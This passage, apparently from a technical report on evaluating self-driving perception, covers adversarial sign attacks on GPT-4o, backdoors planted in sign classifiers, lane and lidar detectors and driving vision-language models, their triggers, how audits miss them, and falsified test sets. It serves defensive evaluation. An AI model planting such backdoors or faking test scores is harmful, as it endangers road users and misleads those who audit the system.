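The robot test didn't include photographs with a blank sign, which would have shown how much of the effect came from the words. For the photographs without an attack, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs as well as the text. GPT-4o's explanations do suggest that the words mattered. One explanation included the risk that the vehicle could collide with something if it moved forward, but then gave the sign "PROCEED ONWARD" as a reason to think it was safe. The percentages may not hold for current systems, because newer models have overtaken both of the models tested and the researchers didn't test any trained specifically for driving.

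The wording and colours of the signs also affected the measured accuracy. When the attacker wanted GPT-4o to proceed in DriveLM, commands from the search succeeded 66% of the time in plain colours such as black on white, and 84% of the time when the colours were optimised too. An evaluator who tried only plain signs would have concluded that the model resisted 34% of the attacks, rather than 16%.

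## Measuring accuracy when training data are altered

Unlike a printed patch, poisoning changes the model itself, and its effect on the accuracy scores depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants a sign classifier to be unreliable might swap training labels at random, so that the model misreads ordinary signs more often. With a backdoor, the attacker wants the classifier to fail only when the trigger appears. It must still read ordinary signs well, because otherwise it would fail testing and never be installed in a car.

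### What a benign accuracy test can catch

Fernández Llorca et al. point out that an audit of benign accuracy indirectly tests for poisoning. If altered data have made a classifier worse at reading ordinary signs, its score on a trusted test set falls, and the developer can reject the classifier without knowing the cause. The test is indirect because careless labelling or a shortage of winter images would lower the score too. Fernández Llorca et al. think it unlikely that a model damaged like this would go into production.

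Overall accuracy is best at revealing poisoning when the damage is broad. Suppose only 60 of 10,000 test images show roadworks signs, and poisoning cuts the number that the classifier gets right from 57 to 30. Overall accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.7%, which could be mistaken for chance variation, while accuracy on roadworks signs falls from 95% to 50%. Accuracy scores for each class would reveal the damage if the auditor has a baseline, such as scores from an earlier version of the model or from one trained on data from another source.

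Even a careful test of this kind can miss a backdoor, because ordinary test images don't contain the trigger. Fernández Llorca et al. consider backdoors the more severe vulnerability for this reason, and they want every production model to undergo a separate backdoor audit.

### The scores a backdoor test needs

Testing for a backdoor takes three scores: accuracy on untouched inputs, accuracy on inputs with the trigger, and the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. The success rate should leave out inputs that already belong to the chosen class. If the chosen label is "speed limit", for example, the model is correct when it gives that label to a speed-limit sign with the trigger.

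A clean model should take the same tests, because a sticker can make a sign harder to read without any backdoor. Suppose a tester has one clean and one backdoored classifier:

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 untouched images: right | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| 500 triggered stop signs: right | 96% | 5% |
| 500 triggered stop signs: read as "speed limit" | 1% | 93% |

On the untouched images, the two models' accuracy differs by 0.2 percentage points. If the tester used a separate set of 10,000 images for each model, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.2 points, so the difference would be about one standard error. Testing both models on the same 10,000 images makes the comparison more precise. If the models disagreed on only 100 images, with the clean model right on 60 and the backdoored model right on 40, the difference would be two standard errors.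 Even that would be poor evidence of a backdoor, because training a model twice on the same clean data can produce a difference this large.

On the triggered stop signs, the backdoored model gets 25 of 500 right and the clean model 480, a difference too large to be sampling error. But if triggered inputs are rare, they barely change the backdoored model's average accuracy over all traffic. If one input in 100,000 is triggered, the 92.8-point gap between the model's two accuracies lowers its average by 0.00001 × 92.8, or less than 0.001 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 inputs would have only about a 10% chance of including a triggered one.

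An auditor who receives a trained model usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so they can measure its accuracy only on unaltered inputs. Published scores on triggered inputs come from researchers who planted the trigger themselves.

### The first demonstration on traffic signs

*BadNets* (2017) showed how large the difference between these scores can be. The researchers trained the Faster R-CNN detector on 8,612 images of American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added an image about the size of a sticky note (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower) to some of the training signs and labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

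| Trigger used in training | Average accuracy, untouched | Speed-limit signs, untouched | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The paper reports that the backdoored models would pass validation because their average accuracy was comparable to the clean model's. However, accuracy on untouched speed-limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points, so a tester who compared the bomb version with a clean model class by class would have had a reason to investigate. The drop would not have shown that a trigger existed or what it was.

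In another version, the yellow square made the model give a random wrong label to any sign. The backdoored model's accuracy was 86.4% on untouched images and 1.3% on images with the square. The square alone lowered the clean model's accuracy by 8 points, from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoor accounts for most of the remaining fall in the backdoored model. The researchers also tested a single photograph of a stop sign with a real sticky note on it, and the backdoored model labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

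The backdoor partly survived further training. The researchers kept the layers of the backdoored American model that extract visual features and retrained the rest on clean images of Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of signs without the trigger, compared with 72.7% for a Swedish model built from the clean American one, so a developer choosing between the two by benign accuracy would have picked the backdoored model. On signs with the trigger, the backdoored model's accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the clean version.

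### Later backdoors in driving models

Researchers have since planted backdoors in more specialised driving components. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used traffic cones and patches of mud as triggers. *Mirage* (Parsons and Li, 2026) attacked lidar detectors. *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) and *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked vision-language models.

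| Study and model | Training data altered | Score without trigger, clean → backdoored | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, LaneATT | 10% | Accuracy 75.0% → 74.2% | 76% |
| Parsons and Li, PointPillars | 0.5% | mAP 63.6 → 57.5 | 73% |
| Wang and colleagues, DriveVLM-Large | 2.5%, 5% and 10% | Most scores rose | 90% on average |
| Liu and colleagues, two models | 10% | No noticeable drop reported | 0% to 46% |

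The success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four attacks. In the lane tests, the attacker wanted the detector to miss the lane lines, shift them by 60 pixels or rotate them by 9 degrees. For the shift and the rotation, the success rate is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. A point can't be within 20 pixels of both the true line and one 60 pixels away, so a 74% success rate for the shift means that at most 26% of the points were correct. But a rotated line stays close to the true one near the pivot, so even a clean detector would score above zero. The success rate for the rotation should therefore be compared with a clean detector's score on the same images.

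Liao and colleagues tried five kinds of backdoor on four lane detectors and found that a backdoor can lower benign accuracy. On the CULane dataset, the loss ranged from 0.05 to 11 points. They also photographed real cones on closed roads by day and night. In these 100 images, the success rate for the shift was 57%, compared with 74% on stored images. When they added artificial rain, blur or occlusion, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%.

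An attacker can sometimes plant a backdoor in a model without changing the training labels. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes an attack that replaced 200 training images with altered versions whose lane labels were still correct. The backdoored models detected lanes as well as before on clean images, but rotated the detected lanes when the trigger appeared.

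Parsons and Li kept the labels correct too. In 16 of the 3,260 training frames, they added a cluster of lidar points to one car so that the detector would associate the cluster with cars. They then added the same cluster to 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists in simulation. An attack counted as a success if the person disappeared from the detector's output and a car appeared within 3 m. The attack succeeded on 63% of the pedestrians and 83% of the cyclists.

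The 6.1-point fall in mAP may have little to do with the attack, though it looks large enough for a tester to notice. The starting score belongs to a published model, which Parsons and Li then trained further on the altered data. When they repeated this with a cluster of random points, mAP fell by 7.7 points. They conclude that the poisoning itself had a negligible effect on mAP. That is plausible, but the second model also trained on altered frames, so further training on clean frames would have been a better comparison.

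With the random cluster, the detector also labeled 42% of the people as cars, and with either cluster it detected almost no one as a person. Adding 1,000 points around a pedestrian might hide the pedestrian from an unpoisoned detector as well, and a comparison between two poisoned detectors can't show how often this happens. The results also depend on the confidence threshold for counting a detected car. On SECOND, another lidar detector, the random cluster did better than the designed one at a threshold of 0.1 (57% against 48%), but the designed cluster did better at 0.5 (26% against 8%). Parsons and Li trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of these differences.

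Wang and colleagues combined two triggers, graffiti on a wall and a question in Chinese instead of English. The model inserted the attacker's text only when both were present. A tester who tried graffiti with English questions, and then Chinese questions on ordinary streets, would have found nothing. Pairing 30 styles of graffiti with questions in 10 languages gives 300 combinations to test. Without the trigger, the model gave the attacker's response in at most 0.2% of cases on average. Most of its scores on clean tasks were higher than the unattacked model's, so a tester looking for lost performance would have missed the backdoor.

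Liu and colleagues overlaid faint reflections on the front camera's training images and put a long irrelevant text, such as an announcement of a funny story, before each correct answer. The answers stayed correct but arrived late. For one combination of model, reflection and text, the average answer grew from 177 to 229 words, although the trigger worked on only 28% of the inputs. If the other answers kept their usual length, the affected ones were about 186 words longer. At 100 words a second, that is a delay of nearly two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 26 m. Accuracy doesn't measure this delay, so a test of such a model should also record response times, including the longest ones.

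The share of altered data is a poor measure of the danger. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for general vision-language models, image triggers that worked poorly with 1% of the data altered had consistently high success rates at about 5%. The effect on clean tasks varied with the trigger. In the *BadNets* tests on handwritten digits, altering more images made the trigger work more reliably but increased errors on clean images.

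### Tracing and inspecting the data

A developer can record who supplied each image, when and where it was taken, and who labelled it. Storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each file when it arrives lets the developer detect any later change. But fingerprints can't detect a trigger that was already in the scene. If someone fixes an object to parked cars on a street where a company collects data, the recording is authentic and the labels are right. Once a trigger is found, the developer can still use the records to identify other images from the same place or supplier. The records should also cover any pretrained model that the developer downloads, since *BadNets* showed that such a model can contain a backdoor.

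Inspecting a sample of the images is more likely to reveal alterations when they are common. If 16 of 3,260 frames are altered, a random sample of 100 has about a 39% chance of including at least one. If 10% are altered, a sample of 50 almost certainly includes several, but the inspector still has to recognise them. Liao and colleagues tested three programs that look for signs of image manipulation. One flagged 59% of the images from an earlier mud attack on CULane but under 3% of the team's own images, in which an image generator had blended the mud into the road. The team also asked a vision-language model to look for anomalies in 100 altered images, and it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

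Detection rates this low can make a scan less effective than picking images at random. The three programs raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of unaltered images. Suppose a program raises false alarms on 5% of unaltered images and detects 2.7% of altered ones, in a dataset where 10% of the images are altered. Only about 6% of the images it flags would be altered, compared with 10% of images picked at random.

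### Retraining on part of the data

A developer with five suppliers of training images can train five more models, each without one supplier's images, and test them all on a set that no supplier has handled. If accuracy rises when one supplier's images are left out, despite the smaller training set, those images are worth inspecting. This can expose poisoning that degrades the model. A backdoor barely affects accuracy on clean images, but when the trigger appears, a model trained without the altered data should give a different output from the backdoored one. The developer could run both models on unlabelled images from the fleet and review the cases where their outputs differ. This works only if the trigger appears in those images, and an attacker may keep it hidden until the attack.

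A stronger method is to divide the training images among many classifiers and combine their predictions by vote. With 50 classifiers and each image going to only one of them, 16 altered images can affect at most 16 classifiers. The other 34 are trained on none of the attacker's data, and if 26 of them classify a triggered stop sign correctly, "stop" still has a majority, whatever the trigger. However, each classifier is trained on only a fiftieth of the data, which usually lowers benign accuracy, and an attacker who alters 10% of a large dataset would probably get altered images into the training data of all 50.

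Further training on clean data takes less effort but does not reliably remove a backdoor. Liao and colleagues retrained a backdoored lane detector on clean images for 50 passes through the data, and the attack success rate fell only from 74% to 64%. They also removed neurons from the detector's last convolutional layer. Removing 50 of the 512 neurons made almost no difference. Removing 400 cut the attack success rate to 16% but also cut accuracy on clean images from 74% to 21%, which made the detector unusable.

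### Scanning a finished model for triggers

When the training data are out of reach, a tester can search the model for a pattern that behaves like a trigger. One common approach looks for the smallest patch that, pasted onto many different images, makes the model give them all the same label. Write $c$ for a candidate label, $p$ for the colours of the patch, and $m$ for a mask that is 1 where the patch covers the image and 0 elsewhere. The search can use intermediate values of $m$ as well, so that gradients can guide it:

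$$\min_{m,p}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,c\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the label $c$. The last term penalises large patches, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The tester repeats the search for every label. If most labels need a patch that covers a third of the sign, but a patch the size of a sticky note is enough for "speed limit", the model may have a backdoor.

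Clean models can also fail this test. Wu and colleagues' printed patch hid stop signs from a detector that had no backdoor, so a small patch that works may only be an evasion attack. The search also assumes a fixed patch at a fixed place, so a scan that finds nothing rules out, at most, triggers of that kind. It would be poorly suited to mud that looks different in every image, and the version above can't represent a question in Chinese or a cluster of lidar points.

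Fernández Llorca et al. call reliable backdoor detection an open research question and suggest running several methods that rest on different assumptions. They mention BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, for comparison, but note a lack of benchmarks for tasks other than vision. They also found no guidelines for checking whether a backdoor test works, though such guidelines exist for evasion attacks.

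A tester can still check a scanner by running it on models known to be clean and on models in which the tester has planted backdoors. Suppose the scanner flags 90% of the backdoored models and 10% of the clean ones. If one supplied model in 100 has a backdoor, only about 8% of the flagged models have one. A model that passes still has about a 0.1% chance of having a backdoor, and more if real attackers use triggers unlike the tester's. An audit report should state whether the model passed, which triggers the scanner can find, and how often the scanner was wrong.

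### When the stored test set was altered too

All these comparisons depend on a sound test set. A supplier that provides both the training and the test images can falsify the reported benign accuracy. Suppose a classifier reads 9,000 of 10,000 test signs correctly, and the supplier relabels 800 of the 1,000 misread signs to match the classifier's answers. The reported accuracy rises from 90% to 98%, although the classifier reads signs no better than before.

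The same can happen without anyone altering the test set separately. If an attacker plants a backdoor in a dataset before the developer splits it at random, triggered images end up in both the training and test sets. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 test images are triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit". The backdoored model from the earlier example gives 465 of them this label, which counts as correct, and scores 97.6% on the whole test set. The clean model classifies nearly all of them as stop signs, which count as errors, so it scores lower, at about 93%.

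A large distortion of the score is fairly easy to detect, because altering $k$ of $N$ test images can change the score by at most $k/N$. To add 8 percentage points, an attacker has to alter at least 8% of the images. If someone independent relabels 100 images chosen at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered images is about 0.02%. In a class with only 60 test images, altering a handful can change the class's score, so the independent labeller should check every image in that class.

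Relabelling doesn't help if the supplier replaced difficult images with easy ones, since the easy images are correctly labelled. The developer needs to compare the test set with the original recordings, or with the planned mix of places, weather and sign types. A small test set from another source is a further check. On 1,000 independent images, a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would usually score between about 88% and 92%, well below a reported 98%. Different traffic could also cause such a gap, so the two sets should come from similar conditions. It is safest for a separate team to record and label the second set, and to keep both the images and the scoring program where neither the data supplier nor the model's developers can change them.

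## Comparing models by both scores

When a developer tests several models on a sound test set, the model with the highest benign accuracy often does not have the highest adversarial accuracy.

### What one score reveals about the other

Benign accuracy sets a ceiling on adversarial accuracy under evasion, but it doesn't indicate how far below the ceiling a model will fall. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained image classifiers in ten different ways and attacked each one with ten-step PGD. Four of their results show how loosely the scores are connected:

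| Photographs | Training method | Benign | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 93.5% | 7.9% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Locally linear regularisation | 93.4% | 52.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% |

CIFAR-10 has small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, and Restricted ImageNet has photographs from some of the classes in a much larger collection. Both regularisation methods discourage sharp changes in a network's output when the image changes slightly. On Restricted ImageNet, the two benign scores are almost identical, but the adversarial scores are 45 points apart. On CIFAR-10, the benign scores differ by nearly 11 points and the adversarial scores by less than a point.

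In Sato and Chen's lane tests, benign and adversarial accuracy even ranked LaneATT and PolyLaneNet in opposite order.

The gap between the scores is no better a summary. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, Meyers (2025) calls a model robust if the gap is small. But if 30% of the signs in a test set are stop signs, a classifier that labels every sign "stop" scores 30% on both measures, so its gap is zero. Less extreme cases occur in practice. On Restricted ImageNet, one of Yang and colleagues' models scored 90.3% benign and 82.3% adversarial, and another scored 88.9% and 82.1%. The second has the smaller gap, although it is worse on both scores.

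### An argument that robustness must cost accuracy

The usual way to raise adversarial accuracy is adversarial training. At each step, software attacks the current batch of training images and then adjusts the model's internal numbers $\theta$ to lower its loss on the altered versions:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes within the perturbation budget. Adversarial training is slow because, with a ten-step attack, each adjustment to the model's weights takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

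Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, asked whether adversarial training lowers benign accuracy. With few training images, it raised benign accuracy, especially for handwritten digits, perhaps because the altered images worked as extra training examples. The benefit shrank as the number of training images grew, and the adversarially trained models eventually had lower benign accuracy than ordinarily trained ones.

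To explain the loss, they invented a simple task in which some loss is unavoidable. Each case belongs to one of two classes, $y=+1$ or $y=-1$, and has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

With $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the strong feature gives the right class 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature is right only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained only for benign accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features. On a road sign, the strong feature might be the outline and the weak ones thousands of faint texture details.

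If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, the weak features' mean moves from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the accuracy of a classifier that averages them drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

A cleverer combination of features can't escape the problem. The attack makes a case whose strong feature is right look exactly like an ordinary case from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such ordinary cases make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% benign accuracy makes errors on only 1% of the data, so it can misclassify at most a fifth of them. Under attack, it therefore gets at most a fifth of the lookalikes right, and a fifth of 95% is 19%. (The remaining attacked cases look like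 typical members of the other class, and getting those right would use up the permitted errors less efficiently.) In general,

$$A_{\text{adversarial}}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl(1-A_{\text{benign}}\bigr)$$

With $p=0.95$, a benign accuracy of 96% limits adversarial accuracy to 76%. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

### The reply that image classes are far enough apart

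Yang and colleagues accept the mathematics but deny that it describes real images. In the invented task, cases from opposite classes can lie arbitrarily close together. They measured how close images from different classes come in four datasets, using L-infinity distance on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between classes in training |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
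| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. In every dataset, the distance is more than twice the budget, and test images are also far from training images of other classes.

If all images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by giving each input the label of the closest class. When an attacker moves an image by less than $r$, the image stays less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. If the attacker moves it by exactly $r$, a wrong class can be as close as the right one, but not closer.

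But building this classifier requires every image that belongs to each class, and a developer has only a sample. The closest practical equivalent, copying the label of the most similar training image, generally works poorly on photographs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect scores on new images. The argument therefore removes one reason to think that robustness must reduce accuracy on these datasets, but it doesn't show how to train a robust model without losing accuracy.

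The separation between classes may also fail on the road. In thick fog, the digits on a 60 sign and an 80 sign might differ from their background by fewer than 16 levels out of 255. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels could then turn both signs into the same grey picture, and no classifier could label both correctly. Even in clear weather, a sticker that covers the first digit makes the two signs identical. Distances between classes need to be measured again for each threat model and for the images a car's camera records.

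The strongest evidence that training methods are partly to blame comes from tests of trained models. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones, so it had learned to resist attacks mostly on images it had already seen. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to discourage memorising. They combined it with TRADES, a method that also penalises a network when small changes to an image alter its output. On images of house numbers, dropout raised one TRADES model's benign accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its adversarial accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% benign accuracy, so a gap of about 2.6 points remained.

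Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated the reply, pointing out that even where a perfect classifier exists, current models may owe some of their accuracy to fragile features and lose it when adversarial training stops them from using those features. The disagreement is about whether better methods could eventually prevent this loss, but a developer choosing a model today needs to know how large it is with current methods.

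### The measured cost

Papers on robust models usually report both scores but seldom report what the same network would have scored after ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected this figure for 186 models from the RobustBench rankings. On average, the robust models' benign accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 points lower than that of the best ordinary classifier for the same dataset, depending on the dataset and budget. That comparison mixes the effects of training and better network designs, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture.

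| Dataset and budget | Average benign / adversarial accuracy | Benign loss, all matches | Benign loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.5% / 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.8% / 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.6% / 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points (10 models) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.1% / 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points (30 models) |

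CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. For about half of the models, Bunzel found no published score for the same architecture and used the score of a related one, in some cases a smaller network, so the exact matches are more trustworthy. One of the substitute scores looks like a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model scores 75.1% on unaltered images, and its stated loss of 20.2 points puts the ordinary version at 95.3%. That is exactly the score used for the same substitute on CIFAR-10, a much easier task, and the main ordinary network in the CIFAR-100 comparison scores only 80.8%. The 17.5-point average is therefore probably too high.

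Even the exact matches are rough comparisons, because the ordinary scores come from published papers and model collections with different training recipes. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 under the L-infinity budget used extra training data, which may hide some of the benign accuracy lost to robust training. The newest models date from 2024, but the averages include much older ones. The average benign accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, though better architectures account for some of the rise.

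A buyer may care more about how a robust model compares with the best ordinary one. If the robust version of a network is 8 points less accurate than the ordinary version, and a newer network is 5 points more accurate than that ordinary version, a buyer who could run the newer network gives up 13 points by choosing the robust one. Only the 8 points measured on the same architecture are due to adversarial training.

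All of these results come from general photographs, and there is much less evidence from driving. The random resizing that Chen and colleagues tested on OpenPilot worsened its performance at long range, but random resizing isn't adversarial training, so that result is little help in predicting whether a sign classifier would lose 4 points or 14. A developer can find out by training the same component on the same data with and without attacked images, and repeating the training enough times to average out chance. Comparing the scores for each class is useful because an overall loss of 5 points is more serious if most of it comes from cyclists.

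### Whether attack resistance helps in bad weather

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known test of whether resistance to attacks also helps with natural changes in images. It compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including attacks, often carried over little or not at all to newly collected photographs. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main thing that helped. These results give little support for accepting a benign loss where attacks are rare in the hope that attack resistance will also help in rain or in a new city.

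The comparison allowed for the tendency of models with higher benign accuracy to do better in all conditions. Suppose ordinary sign classifiers that score 93% in clear weather usually score about 82% in rain. An adversarially trained classifier with the same two scores is no better in rain than an ordinary classifier with the same clear-weather accuracy. If the same classifier trained without adversarial examples scores 98% in clear weather and 90% in rain, adversarial training has lowered its accuracy in both.

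More recent work sometimes assumes the opposite. In a 2023 paper included in Meyers's thesis, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth argue that dust, lens flare and failing sensors can produce the same kinds of error as an attack. They treat the failure rate under attack as an upper limit on real-world failures and the benign rate as a lower one, but don't test either limit on natural images. The upper limit is doubtful, because darkness or fog can change most pixels by far more than a typical attack budget allows. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m lost about half of its mAP at night with no attacker present. A low score under attack also doesn't imply a low score in rain, since rain is very unlikely to produce the precise pattern an attack searches for.

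The thesis also concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of real-world adversarial performance. It bases this on the same 2023 paper, which tested many combinations of attacks and defences on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 100 attacked images per test. No defence helped against every attack, and small changes in settings could greatly alter the results. This is good evidence that a model's score under one attack is a poor predictor of its performance under another. But because every attack was on stored images, the paper can't establish how well any metric predicts the performance of working systems under attack.

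The replacement that Meyers proposes also has a problem, because it divides the number of errors by the computing time. Running the same classifier on a computer half as fast would halve its benign failure rate without changing its answers. Under attack, the measure divides by the time the attack takes, so a slower attack makes the model look safer.

A driving team could run several detectors, some adversarially trained, on attacked images and on real rain, snow and night scenes. It could then check whether adversarial accuracy predicts accuracy on the real scenes among detectors with similar accuracy in clear weather. Until someone shows that it does for a given component, that component needs both tests.

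### Choosing between two sign classifiers

Suppose model A scores 98% benign and 30% adversarial, and model B scores 93% and 60%. Let $q$ be the share of inputs that someone attacks, and suppose an error under attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary error. B does less expected harm when

$$0.07(1-q)+0.40\,kq<0.02(1-q)+0.70\,kq,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.30\,k}$$

If all errors are equally harmful, $k$ is 1 and B is better only when more than one input in seven is attacked. If an error under attack does 100 times the harm, the threshold falls to about one in 600, which is still one attacked sign every three days for a car that passes 200 signs a day. If only one input in 100,000 is attacked, B is better only if $k$ is above roughly 17,000. Yang and colleagues likewise note that a self-driving car will mostly meet regular signs, so its designer may be tempted to give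 up on robustness if it lowers accuracy.

The calculation also works with more than two models. Six of the ten CIFAR-10 models that Yang and colleagues trained score lower on both measures than some other model in the set, so no value of $q$ or $k$ could make them the best choice. For the remaining four, the thresholds are:

| Model | Benign / adversarial | Best when $k=1$ and the attacked share is | Best when $k=100$ and the attacked share is |
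|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.8% / 0.0% | below 10% | below 1 in 930 |
| Locally linear regularisation | 91.4% / 22.1% | 10% to 19% | 1 in 930 to 1 in 420 |
| TRADES, medium setting | 85.6% / 46.6% | 19% to 36% | 1 in 420 to 1 in 180 |
| TRADES, strong setting | 84.5% / 48.6% | above 36% | above 1 in 180 |

These thresholds depend on the strength of the attack. If a stronger attack cut model A's adversarial accuracy to 25% and model B's to 35%, the difference would shrink from 30 points to 10. If both kinds of error did equal harm, B would then be better only if adversarial inputs made up more than a third of all inputs.

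An attacker can also wait for the moment when an error does the most harm, so $k$ is partly the attacker's choice, whereas the sum treats attacks as arriving at random. The share $q$ may also depend on the model, since a component that is easy to fool is a more tempting target. If attackers learn that a fleet uses B, which resists one kind of sticker, they can switch to projected light or printed text, which the score of 60% doesn't cover.

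B's advantage also shrinks when an attacker can choose among several attacks. Suppose an attacker prepares attacks on five different signs, tests them on a copy of the model and uses one that works. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one attack works is $1-0.3^5$, or 99.8%, against A and $1-0.6^5$, or 92%, against B. The 30-point difference in adversarial accuracy becomes an 8-point difference in the attacker's chance of success.

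### Weighing risk or ranking by the worst case

Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, developed a more careful version of the risk calculation. They define risk as the probability of damage multiplied by its cost, and count damage only when an attack succeeds and nobody notices it. A fixed budget assumes that every change below the limit goes unnoticed and that someone catches every change above it. They replace it with a curve $\Psi$, which gives the chance that a change of a certain size escapes detection. If $d_i$ is the smallest change that fools the model on image $i$, the estimated probability of damage is

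$$\hat P_{\text{damage}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Psi(d_i)$$

Images that no attack breaks count as zero. For example, three signs might need changes of 2, 8 and 20 levels, which have a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of going unnoticed. The estimate is then 50%.

They tested the method on four CIFAR-10 classifiers with 200 images, and the results show why a single budget can mislead:

| Classifier | Attack success at 2/255 | Attack success at 8/255 | Estimated probability of damage |
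|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Engstrom | 16% | 48% | 0.44 |
| Rice | 20% | 42% | 0.43 |
| Carmon | 13% | 33% | 0.33 |

The Engstrom model looks more robust than the Rice model with the small budget and less robust with the large one. Their risk estimates are almost equal, which is a fair description of the two models given so few images. The Carmon model does best throughout.

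Klemenc and Trittenbach had no people to spot the altered images, so they based the curve on how easily attacks fooled the four models on average. A model's estimated risk therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison. Their formula also ignores how often attacks occur and assumes that every successful attack does the same damage. A developer could account for both by replacing the adversarial error rate with $\hat P_{\text{damage}}$ in the sum for A and B.

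On the road, "unnoticed" also needs a different meaning. Burbano and colleagues' printed signs worked in full view, and a sticker may stay on a stop sign for weeks although every passer-by can see it. "Unnoticed" should mean here that nobody recognises the attack and removes it, or takes control of the car, before it does harm.

The case for ranking models by their worst-case score is that nobody knows $q$ in advance and attackers can raise it at will. Adversarial accuracy doesn't depend on $q$, so a developer can rank by it without guessing $q$, and B ranks above A. The 2023 paper in Meyers's thesis goes further and recommends rejecting any model that doesn't consistently meet a safety standard across several attacks. Every configuration it tested failed. Such a rule can justify keeping a component off the road, but it doesn't help a developer choose between components that all fail.

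Strict worst-case ranking can also lead to absurd choices. A model C that scored 70% benign and 61% adversarial would rank above B, although it would misread 30 of every 100 signs even without an attack. Requiring a minimum benign score for every class prevents this.

Bunzel recommends keeping the two scores separate because combining them loses information. A developer can still choose a model by discarding any that are worse than another on both scores, then any below the benign minimum, and then calculating the threshold for the rest over a range of plausible values. With $k$ at 100, model A beats B for every attacked share from one in a million to one in a thousand, so the developer doesn't need a precise estimate of that share. With $k$ at 1,000, the threshold is about one in 6,000, which is inside that range, so the choice depends on how often attacks happen.

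## From component scores to vehicle behaviour

A component's wrong output does harm only if it changes how the car drives. If a detector misses a stop sign in one frame and finds it in the next, the car will normally still stop. If it misses the sign for two seconds just before the car has to brake, the car may drive into the junction. A score that counts frames gives every missed frame the same weight, regardless of when it occurs or whether the frames around it were also missed. Some researchers therefore also measure system-level effects, which are changes in what the whole vehicle does.

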